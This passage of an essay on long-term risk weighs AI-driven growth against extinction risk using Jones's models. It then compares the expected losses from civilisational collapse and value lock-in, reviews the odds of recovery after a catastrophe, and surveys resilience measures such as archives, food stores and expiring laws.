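Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly ask which speed is safest. Jones, whose growth model linked innovation to population, asks how much danger people should accept in return for getting richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction for every year people use it. People should go on using it until another year's growth is no longer worth the risk to their lives. He estimates that Americans now value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. With these numbers they should stop when the ratio reaches ten, and how soon that happens depends heavily on *γ*:

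| *γ* | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all, whichever row is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the table shows how sensitive the answer is and is not advice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds very little tolerance for extinction risk when *γ* is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

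Longer lives change the result. According to slides by Jones (2025), people with *γ* = 3 would accept a 25% risk if AI halved death rates, since it makes little difference to someone whether cancer or AI kills them. This reasoning suits people weighing two threats to their own lives, but it is much less persuasive to those who care how many people will ever live, because curing cancer would not replace the generations that extinction would prevent.

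Poorer people also have more to gain from growth, so a pace that suits Americans might look far too cautious in Malawi. There is more agreement about spending on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI makes sense in most of his scenarios, even if people place no value on future generations. For the United States that would be roughly $300 billion a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this figure leaves out a great deal, such as the cost of regulation, but the gap is so large that their assumption of wise policy looks doubtful.

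In Jones's simple model, stopping is perfectly safe, so stopping at once can be the best choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner disagree with this assumption, which is more reasonable for a halt to one technology than for a halt to all of them.

### Mill's stationary state

Even if a halt to growth were safe, it might stop values from improving. Friedman's theory that tolerance depends on rising incomes suggests that it would. Mill took the opposite view in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Earlier economists had dreaded the "stationary state", in which wealth and population stop growing. Mill thought it might be a considerable improvement, because people would no longer have to elbow one another aside to get ahead. He wrote that "a stationary condition of capital and population implies no stationary state of human improvement".

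Mill's stationary state is milder than stagnation, because he expected inventions to continue, shortening the working day instead of increasing output. Such a society could keep finding better vaccines and safer reactors, so it would not be stuck with its present dangers in the way Trammell and Aschenbrenner fear. People would also still feel their lives improving, which might satisfy Friedman.

Japan is good evidence that slow growth need not close a society. Its income per person has grown by less than 1% a year on average since the early 1990s, and it has kept free elections and open debate throughout. But it is rather weak evidence about a worldwide halt that lasts for centuries, because its economy has still grown a little and it has had richer and faster-growing countries to learn from.

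### Comparing the two losses

Choosing a speed would be easier if it were clear which danger is worse. Take the value of a good long future as 100%. Let *c* be the probability of a collapse, *r* the chance that technology then recovers, and *w* the worth of the recovered civilisation's future relative to ours, which is below 1 if collapse damages values and above 1 if it improves them. A civilisation that never recovers counts as zero. The expected loss from collapse is then

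*c*(1 − *rw*)

Let *k* be the probability that a bad set of values becomes permanent without a collapse, by one of the routes that MacAskill describes, and *q* the worth of that future. The expected loss from lock-in is

*k*(1 − *q*)

With *c* = 10%, *r* = 0.9, *w* = 0.8, *k* = 5% and *q* = 0.2, collapse reduces the future's value by 2.8% and lock-in reduces it by 4%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

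The two losses overlap because a collapse can end in lock-in. If a fifth of recoveries end in the same bad lock-in, the average worth of a recovered future falls from 0.8 to 0.68, and the loss from collapse rises to about 3.9%. The two losses are equal if just over 22% of recoveries end that way. Going through the dangerous period again would add a few tenths of a percentage point to the loss from collapse.

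Changing one input at a time, and leaving out the overlap, shows how fragile the ranking is:

| Input | Range tried | Loss from collapse | Loss from lock-in | Value at which the losses are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, chance of collapse | 5% to 20% | 1.4% to 5.6% | 4% | 14% |
| *r*, chance of recovery | 0.7 to 0.99 | 4.4% to 2.1% | 4% | 0.75 |
| *w*, worth after recovery | 0.5 to 1.1 | 5.5% to 0.1% | 4% | 0.67 |
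| *k*, chance of lock-in | 1% to 10% | 2.8% | 0.8% to 8% | 3.5% |
| *q*, worth after lock-in | 0 to 0.5 | 2.8% | 5% to 2.5% | 0.44 |

Changing any of the five inputs can reverse the ranking, but *k* matters most because it changes the gap between the losses by more than any other input and published guesses about it differ widely. 80,000 Hours' figure of below 1% for stable totalitarianism would make collapse more than three times as bad as lock-in. Someone who expects AGI soon and agrees with MacAskill about what it could do might put *k* at 10%, which would make lock-in almost three times as bad as collapse.

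The smaller loss can be the better one to work on. If a given sum of money could remove a fifth of the danger of collapse but only a twentieth of the danger of lock-in, spending it on collapse would save about 0.6 points, and spending it on lock-in would save about 0.2.

### How likely survivors are to recover

Researchers have studied *r* more carefully than the other four inputs. *r* has two parts, because survivors must avoid dying out and their descendants must then rebuild industry.

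Luisa Rodriguez examines three catastrophes in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* She thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely if half the world's people died, very unlikely if 90% died and the climate cooled sharply, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99% died, which would leave about 800,000 people. She expects the odds of extinction to pass 50% only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

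One reason is that survivors would not have to produce all their own food immediately. Leftover food and supplies could keep a smaller population alive for one to ten years while people learned to farm and fish. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez expects more than 50 million of them to have the skills, land and supplies to carry on.

The other reason is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the eight million instead lived in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same odds, the chance would be 45%, though Rodriguez finds such odds implausible for groups that large.

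Rodriguez recognises that the weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the groups' fates are independent. If there were a 5% chance of a single disease or climate shock that killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. She also worries that groups might avoid one another for fear of infection and become too small to survive.

How long rebuilding takes matters less for the second part of *r* than one might expect. Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks survivors who could share innovations would regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. Over 20,000 years, the total risk would be at most about 2.3%.

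It is still unclear whether anything could permanently prevent industry from recovering. Earlier generations have used up the coal, oil and metal ores that were easiest to reach, and severe climate change might make farming much harder. Tomasik leans towards thinking ingenuity and scientific records would overcome the shortage of resources, and Shulman also considers the risk of never recovering relatively low.

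A value of 0.9 for *r* is therefore reasonable and perhaps a little cautious. Raising it would not change the comparison much, because even if technology were certain to recover, the loss from collapse would still be 2%, all from worse values after the recovery.

### Why nobody should welcome a collapse

A collapse would improve the long run if *rw* were greater than 1. With *r* = 0.9, *w* would have to be above about 1.11. Some people might believe it is, if they think present values are poor and survivors would get a fresh start. Even if they were right, that wouldn't justify welcoming a collapse, let alone helping to cause one.

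Tomasik's opposition to catastrophes is useful evidence because his own values might have led him to support them. He mainly wants to reduce suffering, and he fears that a civilisation that spreads through space would spread suffering with it. In 2015 he added a note to his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk saying he had become less hopeful that preventing catastrophes would reduce suffering. Even so, the essay holds that people should never support catastrophes, even if a calculation favoured them, because so many others care deeply about preventing them. Anyone who believes that a collapse would bring some benefit should seek that benefit in a way that others can also accept.

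There is nearly always a way to get the possible benefits of a collapse without billions of people dying. To increase the variety of societies, governments could allow more self-governing regions and admit more exiles. To gain time to think before building dangerous technology, they could negotiate a delay.

Moral uncertainty supports the same conclusion. Suppose someone thinks *w* is equally likely to be 1.3 or 0.8. With *r* = 0.9, collapse would gain 17% of the future's value in the first case and lose 28% in the second, an average loss of 5.5%. This average leaves out the deaths, which most moral theories treat as a terrible wrong whatever happens centuries later. A theory that disagrees would have to be almost certainly true to outweigh all the others.

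People who might act on a high estimate of *w* have another reason to distrust it. Forecasters disagree widely about whether values would improve after a 90% die-off. If many people make such estimates and each can act alone, the person who acts will tend to be whoever overestimates *w* the most. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

### Measures that help against both dangers

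Because the ranking is so uncertain, measures that reduce both losses are attractive. Candidate measures improve different inputs, and some reduce one danger while increasing the other.

**Preserved libraries** could raise both *r* and *w*. Raising *w* from 0.8 to 0.85 would save 0.45 points of the future's value, compared with 0.28 for cutting the chance of collapse from 10% to 9%. Toby Ord recounts in *The Precipice* that soon after the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his chief librarian about microfilming the record of civilisation and burying copies around the country. The librarian planned for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped the project, partly for fear of causing panic and partly because they expected the libraries of university towns to survive anyway.

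They were probably right about books. Skills and habits of argument are harder to save, so a good archive would include practical manuals, recordings of people at work and accounts of how earlier reformers won their arguments. It would protect against lock-in only if some copies lay beyond the reach of any one government, unlike the books the Qin dynasty ordered people to burn.

**Food and power resilience** mainly reduces *c* and makes the collapses that still happen less severe. Finland stores enough grain for at least six months, and other countries could do the same. Researchers are studying foods that need little sunlight, such as seaweed, for use in a nuclear winter. Local grids that can run when the national one fails would keep water pumps and hospitals working. These measures do little directly against lock-in, though a society that can feed itself in a crisis gives a would-be dictator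 fewer excuses. They could make lock-in more likely if one authority controlled all the stores, because whoever rations food in a famine can also punish critics. Many local stores would be safer than a few central ones but would cost more to run.

Governments have little incentive to prepare for the worst cases. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that they gain little by planning for a future in which their country probably no longer exists. Charities may have to pay for much of this preparation.

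Tomasik is sceptical of shelters and other recovery measures, partly because leaders who expect to survive a disaster might take less care to avoid one. This is a fair objection to bunkers for ministers, but a government seems very unlikely to risk nuclear war because it has seaweed farms as a backup food source.

**Many independent centres of learning** would help against both dangers more directly than the other measures. Communities of scholars can pass on skills that books leave out, and a regime would have to close every one of them to end open inquiry. It would make sense to support universities in places that a northern war might spare, such as New Zealand, Uruguay and southern Chile, and to give them their own archives and workshops. Soros's grants to Soviet scientists suggest that keeping scholars at work need not cost much. The centres must be independent in practice, though, because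 fifty universities that rely on the same donor, cloud storage and AI models could all fail together.

Bostrom's urn illustrates a danger of letting many research centres act independently. If each of fifty centres had a 1% chance of releasing something disastrous, the chance that at least one did so would be about 39%. In most subjects, such as history and astronomy, the danger is negligible, so it is reasonable to let anyone study them without permission. Common rules make sense for research that could produce a pandemic virus, and governments can restrict that research without controlling what people say about politics or religion.

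**Laws that expire** help mainly against lock-in. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Madison objected that gaps between governments would be dangerous, and that nobody could rely on property or contracts that might soon lose legal protection. MacAskill more modestly proposes that new laws and institutions end after a fixed time unless people renew them, especially in areas where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as the ownership of resources in space. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations for a permanent arrangement started five years later. He says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

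England's press shows how well an expiry date on a restriction can work. The Licensing Act of 1662 required printers to get approval before they published a book, but Parliament had passed it only for a limited period. In 1695 the House of Commons declined to renew it, mostly because of practical complaints such as the printers' monopoly and delays to imported books. Licensing ended permanently without members having to agree that the press should be free, because the law lapsed unless they agreed to keep it.

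Expiry dates on laws are a weaker check on a government that can get any renewal it wants, and they could do harm in a collapse. If a disaster stopped a parliament from meeting, laws that protect dissenters would lapse along with laws that restrict them. Emergency powers and limits on speech should therefore expire by default, while the rights to publish, criticise and vote should continue until people deliberately change them.
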